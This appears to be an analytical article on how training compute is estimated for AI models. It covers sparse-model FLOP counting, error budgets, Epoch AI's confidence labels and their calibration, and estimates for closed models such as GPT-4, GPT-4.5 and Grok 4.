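| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 2.98 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.75 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
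| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.42 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.08 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.24 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.18 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Beam (Reflection, 2026) | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.34 × 10²⁴ | – |

The matches suggest that Epoch AI used the formula, so they aren't independent evidence that the figures are right. All the figures leave out attention and any compute for reinforcement learning. The figure for Behemoth is the least certain, because Meta announced the model while still training it and gave 30 trillion tokens as a minimum for the data mixture.

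Total parameter count is a poor guide to how models rank by training compute. Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion, but both use 17 billion per token. Meta trained Scout on more tokens, so Scout took nearly twice as much compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, so each trillion training tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. It would pass V3's pretraining compute after a little over 11 trillion tokens.

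### gpt-oss-120b, where the chip-hours are the main evidence

OpenAI published almost everything about the architecture of gpt-oss-120b, including its 116.8 billion total and 5.1 billion active parameters, but described the training data only as "trillions of tokens". Operation counting is therefore impossible without guessing the number of tokens. The model card does report that training took 2.1 million H100-hours. This figure appears in the section on pretraining, so it probably excludes the later reinforcement learning.

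OpenAI doesn't state which number format it used in pretraining. It released the expert weights in a roughly 4-bit format, but it introduced that format in post-training, so the release format is weak evidence of the pretraining format. The estimator has to guess both the format and the utilization. Each guess implies a number of training tokens, which helps the estimator judge how plausible the guess is.

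| Assumed speed | Training compute | Implied training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 21% of the 16-bit peak, as in Beam's run | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 51 trillion |
| 40% of the 16-bit peak | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 97 trillion |
| 33% of the 8-bit peak | 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 trillion |
| 40% of the 8-bit peak | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 194 trillion |

Epoch AI lists 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which fits the third row. The chips would have had to run at 66% of their 16-bit peak, so the figure makes sense only if OpenAI trained largely with 8-bit numbers. It also implies four times as many tokens as Meta used for Scout, which had the highest count among the models above. OpenAI may have repeated its data many times, and it is worth training a small model for unusually long if many people will run it. But if gpt-oss-120b saw 40 trillion tokens, its compute was about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the chips ran at 16% of their 16-bit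 peak. That would be low but not absurd for a very sparse model, and Epoch AI's figure would be four times too high.

An estimator can't assume that models released together were trained on the same amount of data. OpenAI writes that gpt-oss-20b needed "almost 10x fewer" GPU-hours than gpt-oss-120b, and Epoch AI's figure of 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP for the smaller model is about a ninth of its figure for the larger one. But gpt-oss-20b has 70% as many active parameters, so if GPU utilization was the same in both runs, it must have trained on about a sixth as many tokens.

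### Sparse attention

The attention term matters more for sparse models than for dense ones of similar quality, because activating only some experts for each token reduces the computation from weights but not from comparing tokens with each other. Zhao and colleagues count 155 billion FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. This is 23% more than six times the active parameter count, at a context length of 4,096 tokens. For Llama 3.1-405B, attention adds 4% at 8,192 tokens.

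Many developers now also limit attention. In gpt-oss-120b, half of the 36 layers let each token attend only to a window of 128 tokens, and the other half have no such limit. For a windowed layer, the window length replaces the context length in the attention formula. The attention width can also differ from the width of the token representation. This model's attention blocks have 64 heads of 64 numbers each, or 4,096 in total, but the model represents a token with 2,880 numbers.

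At the model's full context of 131,072 tokens, attention in the unrestricted layers would take about 58 billion FLOP per token in training, and attention in the windowed layers about 0.1 billion. The windows therefore halve the attention compute, but the total is still nearly twice the 31 billion FLOP for the weights, which is all that 6ND includes. At 8,192 tokens, attention would add about 12% to the 6ND figure. OpenAI hasn't published how many tokens it processed at each length.

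Other designs learn which earlier tokens to use. A small network scores the tokens in the context, and the full attention calculation covers only those it selects. The estimator can then replace the context length with the number of selected tokens, but has to add the compute used for scoring, which still grows with the context length. If the developer trained with ordinary attention first and switched later, the estimator has to count the two phases separately.

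### Dense models converted to sparse ones

Some developers start from a trained dense model, copy each feed-forward block several times to make the experts, add a router and continue training. This is called upcycling. The two phases have different active parameter counts, so the total is:

C = 6 × N₁ × D₁ + 6 × N₂ × D₂

N₁ and D₁ are the dense model's parameters and tokens, and N₂ and D₂ are the active parameters and tokens of the sparse phase. Suppose a developer trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, converts it to the 8x1B design with two active experts, and trains the converted model on another 500 billion tokens. The total is 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. Applying the final model's 1.75 billion active parameters to all 2.5 trillion tokens would give 2.6 × 10²², about 50% more than the correct total. Counting only the sparse phase would give 5.3 × 10²¹, less than a third of it.

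The second mistake is easier to make when someone else trained the dense model, because the new report may describe only the later phase. Epoch AI's rule on pretrained base models requires the total to include the first phase, regardless of who ran it.

### A variable number of experts per token

A few models let the number of active experts vary, so that easy tokens get less computation. Meituan's LongCat-Flash, for example, activates between 18.6 billion and 31.3 billion of its 560 billion parameters, averaging about 27 billion. The formula still works if N is the average over all training tokens. Using the maximum would make the estimate 16% too high, and the minimum 31% too low.

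When the number of active parameters varies by token, the developer has to supply the average, because the architecture gives only the minimum and maximum. The average can also change during training as the router learns, so a measurement from the finished model may not describe the whole run. If a report gives only a range, chip-hours may be better evidence of training compute.

### Operations and capability

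All these calculations estimate how many operations the chips performed, so the compute column doesn't show whether an operation improves a sparse model as much as it would a dense one.

Zhao and colleagues write that sparse models match or beat dense ones with an order of magnitude less computation. Their main evidence is a comparison with Llama 3.1-405B, which by their count takes 2,448 billion FLOP per token, nearly ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3. But V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1-405B and used different data and training methods, so sparsity may account for only part of the gain. Qwen's dense 72-billion-parameter model takes just 1.6 times as many FLOP per token as V3 by their count. Even that ratio is doubtful, because their figure for Qwen, 394 billion FLOP per token, is less than six times its parameter count.

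Liew and colleagues ran a more controlled test, converting dense models of 15 million to 200 million parameters into sparse ones with 4 to 32 experts and using the same number of training tokens in every run. At a given active size, models with more total parameters predicted text better. This supports the idea that sparse models perform better for the same number of operations. However, all the models began as dense ones, and the largest had at most about 5 billion total parameters, less than a hundredth of V3's 671 billion. The sparse models also improved more slowly after a longer dense phase, so two models with the same total FLOP could differ in quality.

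Operations in a sparse model can also take more chip time than those in a dense one. V3's weights alone fill about 1,250 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so DeepSeek had to spread the experts over many chips and send tokens between them. During training, this communication occupied up to 20 of each H800's 132 processing units. A sparse model can therefore use fewer FLOP than a dense one without reducing chip-hours by the same proportion.

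Epoch AI applies no multiplier for sparsity, so the compute column measures only the arithmetic done in training. A multiplier would have to vary with the number of experts, the model's size and the length of training, and Liew and colleagues' experiments are far too small to estimate one for models like V3. Researchers who use compute to predict capability would do better to leave the FLOP counts unchanged and add the ratio of total to active parameters as a separate variable.

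## Confidence levels and the error in a single estimate

Epoch AI labels each record Confident, Likely or Speculative. Each label stands for a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value for nine records out of ten.

| Level | 90% interval | Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude | Half of all errors should be smaller than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | 0.29 | A factor of 1.6 |
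| Likely | A factor of 10 either way | 0.61 | A factor of 2.6 |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 either way | 0.91 | A factor of 4.1 |

Epoch AI specifies only the intervals. The last two columns are calculated from these by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, where 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The interval for a Confident record extends a factor of 3 in either direction, so the standard deviation is log₁₀(3), or 0.477, divided by 1.645, which is 0.29. Llama 2-70B is a Confident record at 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so its interval runs from 2.7 × 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

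The standard deviations also determine how far apart two estimates must be for their order to be reliable. If the errors are independent, two Confident estimates must differ by a factor of 4.7 for the chance of a wrong order to fall to 5%, and two Likely estimates must differ by a factor of 26.

The error in an estimate also matters when a model is close to a regulatory threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI keeps a list of models above that threshold, with entries up to mid-2025, and labels each estimate High-precision, Low-precision or Speculative. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, labeled Low-precision. If Low-precision means the same as Likely, there is a 37% chance that the true figure is below the threshold. Epoch AI still counts the model among the 33 above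 the threshold. It lists 22 others separately because it believes they are below the threshold but can't rule out that they are above it.

### One label for three values

A model's confidence label reflects whichever is most uncertain: its training compute, parameter count or dataset size. The label therefore sets an upper limit on the error in the compute figure, and the actual error may be much smaller. Suppose a developer reports a model's compute but not its dataset size. If someone later adds a guess at the dataset size that could be off by a factor of ten, the label drops from Confident to Likely, even though the compute figure is no less certain than before.

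Filtering out Speculative records to get reliable compute figures may also remove some good ones. Where the columns for lower and upper bounds on training compute are filled in, they are a better way to select reliable figures.

The compute figure can also be less certain than either the parameter count or the token count. If an estimator knows each count only to within a factor of three, both are Confident, but their product is uncertain by a factor of 4.7, so the record should be Likely.

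### Width of the interval and quality of the source

Epoch AI also describes the levels in a second way, which Our World in Data reproduces next to the intervals. It depends on where the information came from:

- **Confident**: a primary or otherwise reliable source gives specific technical details, such as a paper stating that a laboratory used 30,000 H100s for 45 days.
- **Likely**: the method is the same but the inputs are less reliable. They may come from a detailed leak, an engineer's remark on a podcast, the size of a data centre that Epoch AI tracks, or "a vague but trustworthy source".
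- **Speculative**: the figure is a best guess, based for instance on the compute of models with similar capabilities.

The two descriptions agree in easy cases. For example, 16-bit training on 30,000 H100s for 45 days at 30% to 50% utilization would use between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range is well within a Confident interval.

A confidence label's error interval and its source description can conflict when an estimate relies on a leak. A detailed leak can give the number of chips to within a few percent, which would justify a narrow interval, but the source description allows nothing better than Likely. Epoch AI's FAQ goes further and mentions leaked sources as a reason for the Speculative label. The documentation uses GPT-4, whose figure comes from secondhand reporting about the hardware and training time, as an example of a Speculative estimate, but the list of models above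 10²⁵ FLOP labels it Likely.

Epoch AI's answers also put developers' vague phrases, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points, under Speculative. The other description of the levels would make such figures Likely, since a developer is surely a trustworthy source. The width of the interval depends on the phrase. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The entry, 3.4 × 10²⁵, is a factor of three from either end, which is narrow enough for Confident, but the list labels it low-precision.

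Other entries on the list also seem to follow neither description consistently:

- Grok 3 has the top label, although its figure depends partly on available hardware and on statements by xAI and Elon Musk.
- Claude Opus 4 is Speculative at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but Epoch AI writes that the true figure is probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. That range spans a factor of 4 from end to end. A Speculative interval spans a factor of almost 1,000.

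A single error factor is a poor way to express doubt about a leak, because the estimate may be accurate to within 30% if the leak is genuine but could be off by almost any amount if somebody made it up. If the estimator thinks the leak has a 95% chance of being genuine, a narrow 90% interval can be justified. If that chance is 80%, the 90% interval has to be wide enough to cover half of the cases in which the leak is false. A small change in trust can therefore move a record by a whole confidence level.

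The confidence label should depend on the width of the error range, since that is what matters for calculations. Source quality gives users some idea of how likely a figure is to change, so it would work better in a separate column.

### Three graded examples

According to Epoch AI's documentation, a record is Confident if the developer reported the values directly or reported everything needed to calculate them. Otherwise, the estimator chooses a confidence level by considering how much each assumption could affect the estimate.

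Not knowing the utilization doesn't lower an estimate's confidence level. Both ends of the usual 30% to 50% range are within a factor of 1.3 of its geometric mean, 39%. Even if the range were 12% to 56%, as wide as the one found among recent training runs, both ends would be within a factor of 2.2 of its geometric mean.

An unknown number format can matter more. Epoch AI's example of a "Likely" record is MedBERT, whose developers trained it for a week on one V100 but did not report the number format. At 30% utilization, the estimate is 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP using the chip's 16-bit peak and 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP using its 32-bit peak. These estimates differ by a factor of eight. Epoch AI gives a factor of four, which is reasonable because few models can reach the 16-bit peak.

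When the possible values span a factor of four, the confidence level depends on where in that range the estimator puts the entry. An entry at one end could be wrong by a factor of four, which makes it Likely. An entry in the middle could be wrong by at most a factor of two, so the MedBERT record would stay Confident even though the estimator knows no more about the model. But if only two formats are possible, the middle value is certain to be wrong, while the value for the more probable format may be exactly right.

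Epoch AI labels GPT-4 Speculative in its documentation because it had to use plausible ranges for unreported inputs. The entry is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the interval runs from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. The lower end is below the figure for Llama 2-70B, and the upper end is above the one for Grok 4. Few people who have looked at the evidence on GPT-4 would consider either end realistic, which suggests that the middle label on Epoch AI's other list fits better.

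### How separate errors combine

A hardware-based estimate multiplies several uncertain inputs. On a logarithmic scale the inputs add up, and so do the variances of their errors if the errors are independent. The standard deviation of the result is then:

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

Suppose a newspaper reports that a company trained a model on about 10,000 H100s for about three months, and the company discloses neither the utilization nor the number format. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives 20% to 60% as the typical utilization for language models.

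| Input | Central value | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 6,700 to 15,000 | 0.107 |
| Duration | 90 days | 60 to 135 days | 0.107 |
| Utilization | 35% | 20% to 60% | 0.145 |
| Peak speed | 1,400 TFLOP/s | 989 (16-bit) or 1,979 (8-bit) | 0.151 |

The first three ranges are 90% intervals. The peak speed can take only two values. If both are equally likely, its standard deviation is half the distance between them on the logarithmic scale, which is larger than the standard deviation for a 90% interval with the same endpoints.

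The central values give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The combined standard deviation is 0.258 orders of magnitude. Multiplying it by 1.645 gives 0.425, or a factor of 2.7, so the interval is 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all four inputs were at the ends of their ranges in the same direction, the error would be a factor of 5.5, but independent errors usually partly cancel.

This estimate is Confident if judged by the width of its error range, even though it is based on a newspaper report and two guesses. A figure that the developer had published to three digits would get the same label.

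The budget also shows that the number format is the most useful missing fact. Knowing it would reduce the error from a factor of 2.7 to 2.2, while confirmation of the exact chip count from the company would reduce it only to 2.4. Large errors dominate the total because the formula squares them. If the newspaper's chip count could be off by a factor of three, the total error would be a factor of 4.1 and the record would be rated Likely, however precisely the estimator knew the duration.

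Utilization depends partly on number format. Training with 8-bit numbers raises the peak speed, but runs rarely reach the same share of the higher peak, and DeepSeek-V3 reached only about 17% of it. Because a higher peak tends to go with lower utilization, the two errors partly offset each other, and the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller than a factor of 2.7.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives an error budget of this kind for dollars instead of FLOP. It simulated thousands of possible costs by drawing a random value for every input, mostly from log-normal distributions. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% interval for hardware and energy ran from 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. The largest uncertainties were in the price of a chip (a factor of two) and the chip-hours (a factor of three). Combining just those two with the formula gives a factor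 of 3.7, close to the simulated result, so the other inputs added little uncertainty.

Averaging over many models reduces independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose 100 estimates each have an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.25 orders of magnitude, and all use the same utilization assumption, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude. Without the shared error, their average would be accurate to within about 10% at 90% confidence. With it, the average is uncertain by a factor of 1.48, and adding more models cannot bring that factor below 1.46.

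Shared errors matter less in comparisons. If two estimates are too high by the same factor, their ratio is still correct, and an error by a constant factor doesn't change an estimated growth rate. The rule about differences of a factor of 4.7 is therefore too strict for two models from the same developer whose figures use the same assumptions.

### Do the levels match the actual errors?

If the 90% intervals are calibrated, 10% of true values fall outside them, so about 143 of the 1,429 compute figures in the database should be wrong by more than their labels allow. If there were far fewer, the intervals would be too wide.

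As evidence, trackers most often cite Epoch AI's comparison of the two main methods, which never differed by more than a factor of 1.7 on the few models it covered. A note in the 2022 article reporting the comparison rounds this up to a factor of two, and Sevilla and colleagues used that number in their analysis of 123 systems. Each time they refitted their trend lines, they multiplied every estimate by a random number between ½ and 2. Ninety percent of these numbers change an estimate by less than a factor of 1.9, so Sevilla and colleagues assumed smaller errors for the whole dataset than Epoch AI now allows for its best-documented records.

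Erben and colleagues report a larger comparison of 23 models in Epoch AI's data, in which the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 (± 0.68). They point out that each estimate is then about 18% from the geometric mean of the pair. They round this up to 20% and suggest that developers reporting to regulators could leave out training techniques whose combined compute is below that threshold.

An 18% distance from the middle measures only how closely the two estimates agree, and both can have the same error. For example, if Epoch AI overlooked a base model, both estimates would omit the compute used to train it, because the parameters, tokens and chip-hours in the new model's report would not account for that training. An estimator who already knows the operation count may also choose a utilization that happens to agree with it.

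The two methods agree more closely than the Confident label implies. If both had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.29, they would agree to within a factor of 1.7 for only 43% of models, and the chance of this happening five times in a row would be about 1%. They probably agree so closely because developers who disclose enough for both methods leave little to guess, so the Confident interval is probably too wide for such models. We can't use this comparison to judge Likely and Speculative records, because nobody can do both calculations properly for them.

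The intervals may be too narrow because a normal distribution describes uncertainty about inputs such as utilization, but not mistakes. Only about one in 60 records labeled Confident should be wrong by a factor of five or more, but leaving out the base model's compute or using the total parameter count instead of the active one can easily cause an error that large. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they had received few corrections since publishing their dataset and expected miscalculations to be a significant source of error.

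Differences in definition can change an estimate by even more. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used for AlphaGo Zero's self-play, which Epoch AI's current figure apparently leaves out. The two totals differ by a factor of about 500, far more than even a Speculative interval covers, though neither contains a measurement error.

### Revised records and other checks

The best evidence of how well Epoch AI estimates undisclosed values would be a figure that it estimated first and a developer later confirmed or corrected. Such cases are hard to trace because Epoch AI's changelog covers definitions and layout but not changes to individual figures. The revisions to DeepSeek-V3 and AlphaGo Zero don't provide this evidence, because DeepSeek and DeepMind had already published the inputs for both calculations and the revisions came from changes to Epoch AI's method or definition.

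Inflection AI provided an indirect check on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 when it stated that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. Based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor, for which Inflection AI reported 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 would then have used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or at least about 20% more than Epoch AI's entry. This comparison supports Epoch AI's estimate only if Inflection AI knew GPT-4's compute from a source other than the press reports that Epoch AI used.

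Epoch AI tested its benchmark-based method by holding back models of known compute and estimating their compute from their benchmark scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That would make the method more accurate than its usual confidence label implies, at least for models similar to those in the test. However, some of the values treated as known were also estimates. The test used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, while Epoch AI's table from the same year lists 7.93 × 10²⁴ for Llama 3.1-70B.

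Real reference values are rare. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* identifies only two models, BLOOM and OPT-175B, whose hardware use and cost were both known independently. Its estimate of hardware and energy costs for OPT-175B was $700,000, compared with $1.98 million according to the developers' logbook. For BLOOM, the estimate was about $0.8 million, compared with an implied $1.2 million. Both true values fall within the study's 90% interval, but both estimates were too low, and two cases are too few to confirm the interval.

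### What a calibration test would need

A proper test would compare old estimates with figures from developers' own training logs. Epoch AI replaces an estimate when a developer reports the compute, so the test would need copies of the table and its confidence labels from before the disclosure. Dated copies exist because Stanford HAI, Our World in Data and others have downloaded the database at different times.

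Testing the intervals would also require a separate confidence level for compute. The present label covers the whole record, so a record may be Speculative only because its dataset size is uncertain. The compute figures of such records would fall inside the Speculative interval far more than 90% of the time, and the level would look too cautious even if Epoch AI had graded every value correctly.

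Small samples make this test unreliable. With 30 Confident records and calibrated intervals, at least 24 true values would fall inside their intervals about 97% of the time. But if the intervals covered only 80% of true values, at least 24 would still fall inside about 60% of the time, so the test would miss the problem more often than not. It would need at least 100 disclosures for each confidence level to be useful.

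The European Union may eventually make such disclosures more common. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers must document how they estimated their training compute and be accurate to within 30%, which is much stricter than a factor of three. A developer can measure utilization, but an outsider might have to assume it was between 30% and 50%, and the error from that assumption alone could be nearly as large as the rules allow. But records that companies keep for a regulator don't automatically become public.

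Developers would also have to count the same work as the tracker. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data, but note that a recital of the AI Act lists this among the activities that count. A company that followed the recital could report a much higher number than Epoch AI, even if Epoch AI had estimated the final training run perfectly.

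## Closed models estimated from clusters, spending and press reports

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data from its report on the model, and the developers of most leading closed models now do the same. Without published figures for parameters, tokens or chip-hours, an estimator has to infer one of them from indirect evidence, and every type of indirect evidence is incomplete enough to require assumptions.

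| Evidence | What the estimator gets from it | Assumption that carries the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a known cluster | Number of chips | What share of the cluster worked on this model |
| Plausible start and end dates | Training time | That the chips trained this model the whole time |
| Training budget | Chip-hours, after dividing by the price of a chip-hour | What the budget covers and what the developer paid |
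| A comparison by staff, such as "ten times the last model" | A multiple of another model's compute | That the other model's figure is right |
| A leak | Any of the inputs | That the leak is genuine |
| Prices and serving speed | A limit on active parameters | The developer's profit margin and serving hardware |

### GPT-4

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 rests on secondhand reporting, and much of the public detail goes back to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. Longterm Wiki's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* describes that firm's account as a mixture of leaked and inferred information. Reports put the cluster at about 25,000 A100 chips, and Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives a training time of 90 to 100 days. With 95 days and the A100's 16-bit peak speed, a utilization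 of 33% reproduces Epoch AI's entry:

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × (312 × 10¹²) × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The factor of 86,400 converts days to seconds. A duration of 90 or 100 days would change the result by only 5%. With 20,000 chips, the estimate would be 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Utilization matters more, with 20% giving 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 50% giving 3.2 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only if utilization were under 16%.

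These variations all assume that the leaked details are genuine, and the token count is little help in checking them. At 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the reported 13 trillion tokens would imply about 270 billion active parameters, which is plausible, but that count is also unconfirmed. Leaks also get less reliable as people copy them. Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, an anonymous copy of such details, puts the cost of serving GPT-4 on A100s at "$0.0049 cents" per thousand tokens, which could mean about half a cent or a hundredth of that.

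### GPT-4.5

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the number of operations. In an analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, with each range spanning the 10th to 90th percentiles of its estimate. The chips were probably at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI judged the site's size from satellite images and another group's estimate.

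Satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment, so an analyst has to estimate a site's power supply and convert that into a number of chips. In a separate analysis of Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplied an H100's 700 watts by 2.03 to account for other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, which gives 1.7 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 100 megawatts would supply about 59,000 H100s. The smaller allowances in Epoch AI's database documentation would give 73,000. Even an exact count wouldn't show how many of the chips were used for GPT-4.5.

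The first row of the table below uses the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale and the H100's 16-bit peak. With a utilization of 32%, the estimate matches the 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI lists. Each later row changes one input.

| Chips | Days | Utilization | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63,000 | 122 | 32% | 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 40,000 | 122 | 32% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 122 | 32% | 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
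| 63,000 | 90 | 32% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 63,000 | 165 | 32% | 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 63,000 | 122 | 20% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 63,000 | 122 | 50% | 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The entry is also exactly ten times the one for GPT-4, so it may come from a comparison instead. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news article from the model's release, suggested that GPT-4.5 possibly used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o. Its evidence was OpenAI's remark that each new order of magnitude of compute brings new capabilities, which is thin support for a factor of ten. The baseline also matters, since ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o would be 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

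Epoch AI has changed its training compute figure for GPT-4.5. The figure is much lower in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which has entries up to mid-2025, than in its table with entries up to September 2025.

| Model | Older list | Newer table | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 25% lower |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 24% lower |
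| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 times higher |

Epoch AI gives neither dates nor reasons for these revisions. The older list groups GPT-4.5 with models whose compute Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, so the increase probably came from a switch to evidence about hardware. With the middle values for chips and days, the old figure would mean a utilization of just 10%. The revisions also lowered the ratio of Grok 3's compute to GPT-4.5's from about seven to 1.7.

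### Budgets

An estimator who assumes an hourly GPU price and a utilization rate can calculate training compute from Anthropic's remark that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of the 16-bit peak. But $20 million at $3 an hour and 30% of that peak would give 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while $80 million at $1.50 an hour and 40% of the 8-bit peak would give 1.5 × 10²⁶, more than twenty times the second estimate.

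Anthropic narrowed this range by also saying that the model would not be considered a 10²⁶ FLOP model (recorded by Willison, 2025). This may be why Epoch AI's range for it stops at 1.0 × 10²⁶. A developer can rule out a threshold without revealing much else, and this can be more useful to an estimator than a vague budget.

"Cost" can also mean several things. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy. Treating the purchase price as the training budget would overestimate the chip-hours by a factor of 20. The same study finds that pricing chip-hours at public cloud rates gives cost estimates about twice as high, on average, as its depreciation method. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the full development cost of the four models it examined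 in detail, so a budget that includes salaries buys far fewer chip-hours than one of the same size spent only on computing.

Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using a known training cost and rental prices from the cloud provider Scaleway. If Mistral AI had negotiated a discount, the same money would have bought more compute.

### Grok 4

xAI's statements about its models are mostly comparisons, so the estimate for Grok 4 depends on those for earlier models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, Grok 3's pre-training took ten times as much compute as Grok 2, on 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI lists Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Grok 3 at 3.0 × 10²⁶, a little below its entry of 3.5 × 10²⁶. Running 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization would give 3.1 × 10²⁶.

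When xAI launched Grok 4, it indicated that pre-training the model had taken as much compute as pre-training Grok 3. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI also stated it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. Subtracting Grok 3's 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from Grok 4's 5.0 × 10²⁶ leaves 1.5 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, or 30% of Grok 4's total.

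That split between pre-training and reinforcement learning depends on the assumed utilization. One reading of xAI's launch presentation is that reinforcement learning took as much chip time as pre-training. But during reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time generating text, at lower utilization. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix.

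| Assumption about reinforcement learning | Its compute | Grok 4's total |
|---|---|---|
| Same FLOP as pre-training | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Same chip time, 10% utilization against 23% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Same chip time, 3% utilization against 23% | 0.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |

The middle row matches Epoch AI's total, though Epoch AI may have reached it some other way.

The published chip-hours are harder to reconcile with that total. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI scaled it up, and warns that xAI's statements are often vague. Performing 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in those hours would require 57% of the chips' peak 16-bit throughput, and few developers report utilization that high even for ordinary pre-training. If xAI trained with 8-bit numbers, utilization would be a more believable 29% of the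 8-bit peak.

Alternatively, the hours may cover only pre-training. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, 246 million hours yield 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as the entry for Grok 3. This could be a coincidence. If it isn't, Epoch AI's estimates of $490 million and 310 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4 leave out the reinforcement learning. Epoch AI got $490 million both from rental prices and from hardware depreciation plus electricity, but both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement isn't evidence that the number is right.

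### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. It gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5, and Epoch AI's table has no row for the model.

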